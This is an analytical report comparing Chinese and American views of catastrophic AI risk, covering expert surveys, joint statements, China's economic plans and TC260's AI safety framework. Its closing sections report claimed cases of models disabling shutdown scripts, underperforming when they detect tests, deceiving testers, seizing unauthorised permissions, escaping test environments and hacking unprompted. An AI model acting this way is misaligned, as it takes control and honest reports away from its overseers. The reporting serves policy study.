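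Researchers at leading AI companies said they discussed such scenarios regularly and that their bosses encouraged it. University researchers were more sceptical. One said that raising the subject in academia could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

One interviewee, a professor in China, said people on the social network Weibo didn't think an intelligence explosion was possible, or thought it was years away. The professor also said Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". But this is one person's impression, and interviewees described similar scepticism in Germany and the UK. On this evidence, Silicon Valley may be the exception, and American academics may have more in common with Chinese academics than with Americans at OpenAI.

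### Comparing public statements

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements about AI's risks from technical and policy leaders in both China and the US. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank in Washington, was therefore wrong to suspect, as he told a congressional hearing in June 2025, that there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about these risks.

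For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for AGI, then added terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They prioritized officials and scholars at top institutions that advise the government. For the US, they focused on policymakers and statements to government bodies, such as testimony to Congress.

Experts in both countries have warned about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. Chinese examples include the 2021 paper on self-improving AI that Gao Wen co-wrote. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist often called the father of China's internet firewall, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might come to defend their own "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. Unlike American ones, Chinese texts about AI security also dealt with content that breaks the Communist Party's limits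 on speech.

Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and did not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. They called their approach subjective and said it was not systematic or comprehensive.

Their collection can therefore show that a view exists, but not how common it is. If 50 of 100 leading American experts had warned about extinction but only five of 100 Chinese experts had, a researcher who chose the best five warnings from each country would still end up with two lists of equal length. Wasil and Durgin themselves described the Chinese scholars who raised existential risks as an "influential minority".

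### What prominent Chinese scientists have said

Another collection, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), needs even more caution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, and it chose quotations to show that China might cooperate. But the collection reports what several scientists said, and some of their statements are strong.

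**Zeng Yi**, who co-wrote the 2021 survey, is probably the most outspoken. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to rule out catastrophe. Zeng has also compared how a superintelligence might see people to how people see ants. But in a passage that Wasil and Durgin quote, he asks why a superintelligence should be kind to humans if humans aren't kind to other forms of life, and says the main obstacle to living together lies "in humans, not AI".

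**Andrew Yao** of Tsinghua University has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In June 2025 he called for attention to "existential risks". He warned that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough.

**Zhang Ya-Qin**, a former president of the technology company Baidu, directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University. He has compared AI to nuclear technology and said that if humanity had a choice, it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium.

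The views of **Xue Lan**, a public policy professor at Tsinghua, are less clear. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article he co-wrote in the journal *Science*, warned of an irreversible loss of human control. MIRI also says that he, Yao and Zeng, who all help to lead CnAISDA, have expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. This is weaker evidence, because the only remark by Xue that MIRI quotes is a complaint that international agreements on AI are fragmented.

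Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three others in more detail, mostly from speeches and articles in Chinese.

**Huang Tiejun**, BAAI's chairman, wrote in 2015 about machines that surpass the human brain. He was hopeful about them, but said it remained to be seen whether humanity would meet "angels or devils". He also co-wrote the 2021 paper, and in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. More recently he has said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear, meaning that he wants faster work on safety instead of slower AI. Despite his warnings, BAAI hasn't produced much safety research.

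**Zhou Bowen**, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because plotting one against the other would give a 45-degree line. Logogram finds his framework for safe AGI vague, but credits his laboratory with some of China's best tests for dangerous capabilities. Zhou's work suggests that he gives safety some priority, but it is weaker evidence that he fears extinction.

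**Zhang Bo**, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, has worried for years about AI that people can't control or explain. In 2022 he said that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", meaning that neural networks were already unreliable. At the time he dismissed the risk of people using AI to make weapons and worried more about deepfakes. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops its own consciousness. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the risks.

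Some of these scientists may not mean what they say, either because they are repeating an official message or because they want to join a global class of far-sighted technologists. Logogram considers both possibilities but doubts that the statements are meant to fool foreigners, because many come from events in China with Chinese audiences and no publicity in English. ChinaTalk describes a public panel in March 2024, hosted by a Chinese science platform, where scientists who attended an AI safety dialogue in Beijing that month discussed how far away AGI was and whether developers should devote more resources to safety.

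The scientists had some freedom to speak because the Party hadn't yet settled its position on many of these questions. But it is still easier for them to call for more safety research than to say that a project the government supports should stop.

### Chinese researchers and executives who are less worried

People who think AI catastrophe is a distant worry rarely give speeches about it, so collections of quotations under-represent them. Gao Wen's 2024 remark that AGI was a distant possibility is an exception.

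CNBC reported in May 2024 that Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, thought AGI was more than ten years away and feared that AI wasn't improving fast enough. He has an interest in saying so, just as American executives have an interest in predicting that their products will soon transform the world.

Other Chinese scientists doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines the debate over whether the models behind chatbots can become generally intelligent. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025) summarises a January 2025 interview in which Zhu Song-Chun, a leading AI scientist in Beijing, argued that China should not simply copy the American focus on models that need vast amounts of data and computing power. He suggested exploring several other routes, such as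 modelling human thought.

This view is about how to build AGI, which Zhu wants China to do, not about whether AGI would be safe. Someone who holds it may still be less alarmed by each new chatbot.

### Americans disagree just as widely

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the extremes of expert opinion. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks it is effectively zero.

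Many people who work on the most advanced models fall between them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). He also judged current models low-risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards might threaten all of humanity.

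The sceptics include François Chollet, an AI researcher who argued in 2018 that an intelligence explosion was implausible. According to Field and colleagues, he reasoned that constraints and diminishing returns would prevent AI from rapidly improving itself beyond human control.

Knowledge of safety research might explain part of the disagreement. In the 2025 survey of experts, those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them.

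### Who signs joint statements?

Signing a public statement takes more commitment than answering a survey, but the names also depend on whom the organisers asked.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Chinese researchers Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed, but the heads of China's leading AI companies appear not to have.

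Chinese scientists are much more prominent in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. The statement from the Beijing meeting in March 2024 warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Wasil and Durgin list five major signatories, three of them based in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of BAAI. The other two are Stuart Russell, who works in the US, and Bengio, who works in Canada.

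In 2023, participants in the dialogues asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and recommended red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them. The Beijing group said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The mostly Western researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were split over whether to have red lines. One objection was that a limit set too early might block useful work. So these Chinese signatories had endorsed stricter measures than many Western researchers who worry about AI would accept, though people who attend such dialogues are likely to favour strong measures wherever they come from.

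The *Science* article has a more typical balance. Four of its 25 authors worked at Chinese universities: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai.

Two broader appeals followed in 2025. In September, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. In October, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Some Chinese scientists signed each of them. Signatories are hard to count by country because they usually give their employer, not their nationality, and many Chinese researchers work in the US.

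The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the sentence about the risk of extinction from AI, but none of them signed the call for a ban on the technology they were trying to build.

The same few Chinese names appear on one statement after another. This might mean that only a handful of Chinese scientists are seriously worried, or that Western organisers keep inviting people they already know. The absence of Chinese company heads is also ambiguous, because even those who privately agreed with the statements would have little to gain from signing.

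### Is the bigger divide within each country?

Chinese and American AI researchers probably disagree slightly, at least about how likely a catastrophe is. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimates of the chance of extinction from people who had studied in Asia and North America differed by only 5 percentage points. Individual estimates typically differed from the average by about 23 points (one standard deviation). If two equally large groups had averages 5 points apart, the gap would account for only about 1% of the total variation in answers, so knowing where a researcher studied would barely help in guessing their estimate.

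This evidence groups researchers by the region where they were educated, so it doesn't show whether those now working in China and the US disagree. The difference could be larger among the people who matter most for policy. If concern about extinction is concentrated in a few San Francisco companies, an average across thousands of conference authors would not show it.

Settling the question would require a survey that groups researchers by where they work now. It should include engineers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as professors, and offer the questions in Chinese. It should ask respondents how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they would accept a delay to their own next model to make one less likely. Grace and colleagues have already published anonymised data from their survey, so an easy first step would be to break those results down by country, if the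 data allow it.

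## How do Chinese officials present AI's benefits?

Chinese officials present AI mainly as a remedy for economic problems. They hope it will revive slowing growth, make up for an ageing workforce, improve medical care where it is poor and reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. They have made much the same case since 2017, but their emphasis has moved from building an AI industry to getting nearly everyone to use AI. Officials write far less about AGI, possibly because they expect it later than American AI companies do.

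### The economic case from 2017 to 2026

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) calls AI "a new engine of economic development". China's growth had slowed to what officials called the "new normal", and its population was ageing. The State Council expected AI to invigorate the economy and improve schools, medical care and pensions.

The government also hoped AI would help the authorities to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so keep society stable. This is very close to what worried the students at Tsinghua and Peking universities who ranked surveillance first among AI risks.

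The State Council admitted in 2017 that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It wanted China to match the world's best by 2020 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

By August 2025, when the State Council (China's cabinet) issued its AI Plus plan, the priority was getting people to use AI. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its proposals include using AI to breed crops, provide health assistants for everyone and keep old people company.

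China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. EUCLERA's English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, acknowledges that demand is "sluggish", jobs and incomes are under pressure, and the changing age structure creates new problems. Planners want AI to help diagnose patients in local clinics, which should narrow the gap with places that have better hospitals. They also want to raise the number of doctors from 3.1 to 3.7 per 1,000 people by 2030, so they aren't relying on AI alone. They would use robots in industries where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous.

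AI is not well suited to fixing weak demand, because it mostly helps companies produce more. Chinese planners hope that people will buy AI phones, computers and household robots, but workers who lose their jobs to AI will probably spend less.

Technological independence has become more urgent for China since the US restricted exports of advanced chips. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), finds that the new plan puts much more emphasis than the previous one on securing China's own chips, software and data. He notes that officials drafted the previous plan before the main export controls and the boom in generative AI. In the same forum, Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management reports that the Ministry of Finance has proposed favoring domestic products by discounting their prices 20% when government agencies compare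 bids.

Observers disagree about how enthusiastic Chinese officials are about AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new five-year plan and six in the last one. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, counted only 30, but agreed that AI's status had risen. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed an air of confidence. But Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese AI companies were doing. Both impressions could be right, since officials can be confident about AI but careful about what they promise.

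### What the targets count

| Document | Target | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, 1 trillion by 2030 | Size of the core AI industry |
| 2017 plan | 1 trillion yuan by 2020, 5 trillion by 2025, 10 trillion by 2030 | Size of related industries |
| AI Plus | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Spread of new smart devices and AI agents |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | 12.5% of GDP by 2030, up from 10.5% in 2024 | Core digital industries, including many besides AI |

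The AI Plus percentages are the best known and the hardest to interpret, because the State Council didn't say what they are percentages of. They could refer to people, households, companies or devices sold. "Smart devices" include connected cars, AI phones, robots, home appliances and wearables, so someone might count as an adopter by replacing an old phone. If the target meant people who use an AI tool every few months, the 89% of Chinese respondents who did so in the 47-country survey would have exceeded the 2027 level before the government announced it.

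The Five-Year Plan's summary of AI Plus leaves out both percentages, but local governments still use them. The Chongqing Municipal Government's AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the 90% target for 2030.

The industry targets are easier to understand but also hard to check. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said in July 2026 that the "core smart economy industries" were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. That would meet the 2017 target four years early if the "smart economy" covers the same companies as the "AI industry" did, but officials may have widened the category.

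### "Equal weight to development and security"

Chinese officials link AI's benefits to its risks with a slogan that grew out of general economic policy. Jie Dalei of Peking University, in *理论视野下的安全与发展*, traces the slogan's rise to October 2020, when the Party made "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全) part of the guiding thinking for the previous five-year plan. For AI, officials often use a stronger version, "equal weight to development and security" (发展和安全并重). It appears in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), which China announced in 2023.

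"Security" here translates *anquan*, which covers far more than AI. Of the 20 main indicators in the new Five-Year Plan's table, the only two under "security and safeguards" are the capacity to produce grain and energy. A government could therefore give development and security equal weight without giving AI safety nearly as much weight as AI growth.

Jie describes one possible relationship between development and security, in which each strengthens the other. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025), an article in the official magazine *Beijing Review*, presents Chinese AI policy as a balance of this kind. The slogan is less useful when the two conflict, because it doesn't help an official decide what to do about a model that would benefit local factories but might be dangerous.

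Chongqing's AI plan sets growth targets that are easier to enforce than its safety target. By 2030 the city wants 90% AI adoption and a smart-economy industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. It also wants its system for governing AI safety to be "basically sound" (基本健全). The first two targets are numerical, so it will be clear if officials miss them, whereas almost any safety system could pass as basically sound. Growth doesn't always take priority over safety, though, since the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can still keep a chatbot off the market.

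Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes in DigiChina's forum how regulators often handle the conflict. Under "trigger-based regulation", which the new plan endorses for emerging industries, they let companies go ahead, then step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. For driverless cars, they use "sandboxes", where companies can test a product within set limits. Waiting for a trigger is reasonable for a new kind of scam, but it would be a poor way to deal with loss of control because the first clear sign of trouble might come too late for regulators to fix the problem.

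### Falling behind as the greatest danger

Some people in China argue that not developing AI is the least secure choice. The clearest example is Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet security company 360 and a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a political advisory body. According to Insider Monkey's *10 AI Stocks Making Big Moves Today*, he considers falling behind to be AI's biggest security risk. Insider Monkey is a stock-tips site and paraphrases him without giving his words or their context, so this is weak evidence even of Zhou's own view. He also has AI products to sell, and an adviser doesn't speak for the government.

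The State Council made a milder version of the argument in 2017, when it said China had to seize the initiative in AI to protect its national security. In his 2026 speech, Xi made a related complaint, asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a criticism of American chip controls.

This argument makes sense if the danger is that a richer and better-armed rival will coerce China. It doesn't work if the danger is losing control of AI, because a country that races ahead may reach dangerous systems sooner. A person can also believe the argument without ignoring AI's other risks. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that Zhou himself warned in March 2026 about AI agents that carry out hacking.

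### Jobs

Employment is the subject on which officials most openly admit that AI can bring both benefits and harm. The State Council put changes to employment first in its 2017 list of AI's possible problems. In AI Plus, it proposed retraining workers, using AI to assess risks to employment, and steering innovation towards fields that create many jobs.

The 15th Five-Year Plan aims to keep surveyed urban unemployment below 5.5%, improve the early-warning system for job losses, and pay training subsidies directly to companies and trainees. Officials also announced in early 2026 that they were preparing a separate policy document on AI and employment. Some Chinese academics had been pressing the issue. *The Development and Application of AI Technology* (Yao and Qiu, 2025) argued that technological leadership was no longer enough and named employment as one of three major challenges.

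These measures would soften job losses without slowing the adoption that causes them. If the AI Plus target counts robots in use, a robot that replaces a warehouse worker would count towards it just as much as one that fills a vacancy in a nursing home. But the government does take unemployment seriously, since it has set a ceiling and wants a warning system. It also measures unemployment every month, which makes the problem much easier to manage than a disaster that has never happened.

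### Is China building applications while America builds AGI?

Many observers think China is competing to spread useful AI products, while American companies are competing to build AGI. Official documents support this view of China. The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI only once, in a phrase about "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", and the government's work report for 2026 doesn't mention it. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited DigiChina's forum, points out that the Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能) suggests AI with many uses, whereas American definitions usually emphasise human-like intelligence.

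Some Chinese business leaders have also argued for focusing on applications. In 2023 Robin Li of Baidu called building one foundation model after another "a tremendous waste of social resources", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models that applications run on. In an interview with Ren and Yang (2024), *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, 360 Group founder Zhou Hongyi distinguished between building ever-larger models and tying models to particular industries. He thought the second approach suited China because it was short of chips and data. His argument depends on those shortages, so it might change if chips became plentiful.

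Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong offers a different explanation in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*. He argues that China is relatively weak at original breakthroughs (going "from 0 to 1") but excels at scaling up and selling technology ("from 1 to 10"). Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, describes almost the opposite problem in the DigiChina forum. He says that much of China's best research happens in state universities, and that policymakers worry companies don't turn enough of it into products. If Murphy is right, officials may be promoting applications because China is weak in that area.

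Free and open models are weaker evidence of a focus on applications than they seem, because a company can release its models openly while pursuing AGI. The State Council supports open-source AI and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to it. In a discussion among Chinese experts published by ChinaTalk, Xue Lan said that open source should be encouraged and that large companies could make their money from applications and products instead. However, DeepSeek also releases its models openly, and its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has publicly said that he wants to create AGI.

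There is other evidence against a simple division:

- In 2022 AGI researchers from Beijing helped to set up a Peking University institute in Wuhan, in central China, to build a "large-scale social simulator" and test it on the city. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes this as one of two AGI efforts there.
- The Five-Year Plan includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Those would be useful for training frontier models, although they could also run ordinary applications for millions of people.
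- Chinese developers made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models in the world on 10 March 2026, according to figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that Caixin quotes.

The seven models show that Chinese companies compete near the frontier, but they don't show that the companies are aiming for AGI, since a company could want better models just to improve its products. The contrast also oversimplifies the American side. Chorzempa found "striking similarities" between the Five-Year Plan and the White House's AI Action Plan. Both plans promote rapid adoption and open models.

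The Chinese government seems to put AI applications first. At least one leading company and some state-backed researchers want AGI, though, and the government hasn't told them to stop.

### Does Beijing fear AGI less, or expect it later?

A government that expects AGI in 20 years has less reason to discuss an AGI disaster now than one that expects it in two. Suppose two governments both think AGI would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe, but one expects AGI by 2028 and holds emergency meetings, while the other expects it in the 2040s and works on unemployment. Their speeches and budgets would look very different, even though they are equally concerned about a catastrophe.

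Some evidence suggests that people in China expect AGI later than people in the US do. Costigan reads "exploring pathways" as a sign that Chinese policymakers see AGI as a long-term goal. In early 2026, by contrast, Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "a near-term thing", and Dario Amodei predicted something equivalent within one or two years. *大模型及其发展趋势*, an undated text from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, suggests that true AGI could take ten or even twenty years. The institute's director, Zhang Ya-Qin, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so expecting a long wait for AGI evidently doesn't rule out serious worry. None of this shows when China's leaders privately expect AGI.

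Economic plans are also unlikely to reveal fear of catastrophe, because they are written to promote growth. The Five-Year Plan's safety passages mostly describe general systems for managing risk. Catastrophic risk isn't taboo in state media, however. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which Zeng Yi told a *People's Daily* commentator why safety should come first. It included a disclaimer that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's.

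The best test would be how Chinese officials respond when their AGI forecast changes. If they came to expect AGI within a few years and then accepted limits on it that required sacrifices, they had probably said little about the risk earlier because they thought AGI was far off. If they shortened their forecasts and still put adoption first, that would suggest they were less worried about the risk, or thought racing was safer than losing. Researchers could also ask both Chinese and American officials how long a delay they would accept to make AGI safer if it were two years away.

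Spending on safety research would be informative even before then, because learning to control very capable AI could take decades. A government that expects AGI in the 2040s but fears a disaster should already be funding this research.

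## What do Chinese leaders and state documents say about catastrophic risk?

Chinese leaders now say publicly that AI could escape human control and that the state should prevent it. Xi is first known to have used the phrase "loss of control" specifically about AI in July 2026. The most detailed official descriptions of a catastrophe are in TC260's non-binding framework. Several other state documents from 2025 and 2026 barely cover the subject.

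### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It is a diplomatic document addressed to other countries, so it put no new duties on Chinese companies, although TC260 wrote the first version of its framework to implement the Initiative. In a 2024 report on AI risk, CAICT singled out the Initiative's call to prevent risks and keep making AI safer, fairer, and more reliable and controllable. Those aims could also apply to a bank's loan-approval software, so they don't show concern about catastrophic risk.

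The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 had far more authority inside China, but its clause on AI safety doesn't mention catastrophe either. Sheehan argues, mostly from where the clause appears in the document, that it marked a new kind of concern.

Senior officials spoke more openly about AI's dangers in 2025. That January, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven officials, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. That spring, a senior official wrote in an essay that AI and other new technologies could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power, according to *AI Safety in China #20* (2025).

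Xi discussed AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, where he called for monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. Experts brief the Party's top leaders at these sessions, and outsiders see only a summary. At another session in January 2026, he raised the danger of losing control, but he was talking about future technologies in general.

The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026. It has great authority because it shapes budgets and officials' incentives for five years. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, another Concordia AI newsletter, finds a surprising amount in it on safety. Planners want to manage risk throughout an AI system's life, strengthen security assessments and algorithm registration, and build the monitoring, warning and emergency systems that Xi had asked for. The newsletter slightly exaggerates when it says this is the first Five-Year Plan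 to include AI safety, since the previous plan briefly mentioned AI safety technology.

The only specific harms the planners named in these passages were "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". Concordia AI thinks it sensible for a five-year planning document to describe institutions instead of particular risks. That may be why the planners didn't mention loss of control, although they did mention deepfakes, which are also a particular risk.

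Some officials and advisers went further at the annual political meetings where the legislature approved the plan. Li Yuecheng, the industry minister, said that AI must remain under people's control. Qi Xiangdong, an adviser who chairs a cybersecurity company, warned that AI could escape human control.

### What specialists noticed in Xi's WAIC speech

In his July speech, Xi referred to "loss of control" (失控). Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's forum, took this to mean AI systems misbehaving, and said it was Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi made the remark in public, whereas his most substantial earlier remarks on AI had come from Politburo sessions.

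The other phrase was "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, was struck by how prominently Xi placed it. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI, or list it among other governance topics. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary of the speech, safety is the second of Xi's four main points.

Xi's wording closely matches TC260's. TC260 sorts AI risks into three groups. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology itself, such as a model that invents facts. Application risks arise when people misuse AI or when it fails in use. Secondary risks are the wider effects on society, and TC260 includes AI breaking free of human control among them.

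Xi's speechwriters may therefore have had loss of control in mind when they wrote "secondary". But they could also have been thinking of unemployment, which belongs to the same group.

Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment risk as Western researchers understand it, meaning capable AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. She accepts that "inherent" risks could hint at flaws in the design of models. But she points to an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before the speech, in which human control also meant preserving people's judgement and power.

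On that definition, a judge who approves whatever sentence an AI system suggests has lost control, even if the system works exactly as its designers intended. This kind of loss of control doesn't require superintelligence. But the essay is only indirect evidence of what Xi meant, and he could easily worry about both problems.

Lu suggests the tone has changed because Chinese models are now close to the frontier, and because a country that wants to lead on AI governance needs to discuss the dangers that worry other countries. In this account, while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, officials thought regulating applications was enough and saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

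Xi raised loss of control over AI with the Politburo six months before he spoke to foreign guests in Shanghai, so diplomacy can't easily explain all official statements about the risk.

### TC260's framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The changes between versions are the clearest record of how official advisers' thinking has developed:

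| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Added in version 2.0 (2025) | Added in version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | AI shows signs of improving itself; some models have reportedly resisted shutdown and misled testers |
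| Misuse | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Terrorists could retrieve weapons knowledge; developers should keep it out of training data | Plain-language commands are enough to launch complex cyber attacks |
| Open models | Little discussion | Flaws spread to other models; criminals can train malicious versions | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |

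Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the framework's third version, says that TC260 organised research institutes, companies and specialist bodies to write the framework under the CAC's guidance. The writers included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0. The framework is therefore better evidence of what the regulator's technical advisers think than of what the Politburo thinks. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", which overstates its authority.

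None of the framework's versions is binding, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, which gives companies a reason to follow it. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, made this point about version 3.0 in a state television interview reposted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has used the yearly updates to keep its influence while it was in no hurry to write new binding rules.

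TC260 also publishes an English version, so some of the language could be meant for foreign readers. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week instead of at the United Nations a week later, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. Version 3.0 also came out during cybersecurity week, ten days before Xi met Donald Trump at the White House.

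### Loss of control, from scenario to reported behaviour

In 2024, TC260 wrote that it couldn't rule out AI escaping human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the 2025 version of its document sharpened this scenario. It also quotes an expert explanation on the CAC's website that the new principle on loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including "AI breaking loose".

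In 2025, TC260 proposed that people keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system's operation, and that developers install circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. In commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology considered the attention to existential risks one of the most important updates.

A circuit breaker would work well on a trading program that starts losing money, but it would be less useful against a system that has anticipated the shutdown and copied itself elsewhere, the scenario TC260 itself describes.

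TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more alarming because much of it is in the present tense. It says AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI and progress speeds up. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of AI development will go beyond what humans can predict and control.

They also list inadequate alignment during training as a flaw inside AI models. They warn that a model trying to finish a task may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box describes reported cases in which some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after an order to stop, others detected that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, and others broke out of a test environment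 into real systems to get a better score.

Western alignment researchers worry about these same behaviours. Arcesati's doubts may still apply to Xi, but two months after she expressed them, the technical advisers to China's main AI regulator were writing about alignment much as those researchers do.

Such cases can also involve Chinese models. According to the Reuters report, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

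### Weapons, hacking and open models

Version 2.0 is unusually specific about weapons. TC260 warned that extremists and terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Removing dangerous material from the training data wouldn't fully prevent this, because the model could still look it up. Sheehan and Singer thought the passage might be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model involves knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

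Version 3.0 has a separate section on hacking. It predicts that AI will lower the skill needed for an attack and weaken defences that depend on fixed rules. It also describes an AI agent that is given a legitimate task, decides that hacking would help, and attacks without anyone asking it to. The section says this could, in a severe case, cause a large-scale incident without warning. It also says that advanced models have repeatedly carried out simulated multi-step attacks in research and testing.

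Misuse and loss of control can be hard to tell apart. If a company's AI agent breaks into a supplier's network, the company may have to work out whether an employee told it to, a hacker took it over, or it acted without instructions from anyone.

Officials also worry about foreign AI. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote on 13 September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He could believe this without fearing that AI itself will go out of control. Biological risks also remain a concern. A September issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had flagged them alongside loss of control.

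Open models are a harder problem for Beijing because Chinese companies release so many of them. Anyone can download and modify an open model. Version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the resulting risks, according to Sheehan and Singer, but it proposed little more than better assessment of how flaws spread.

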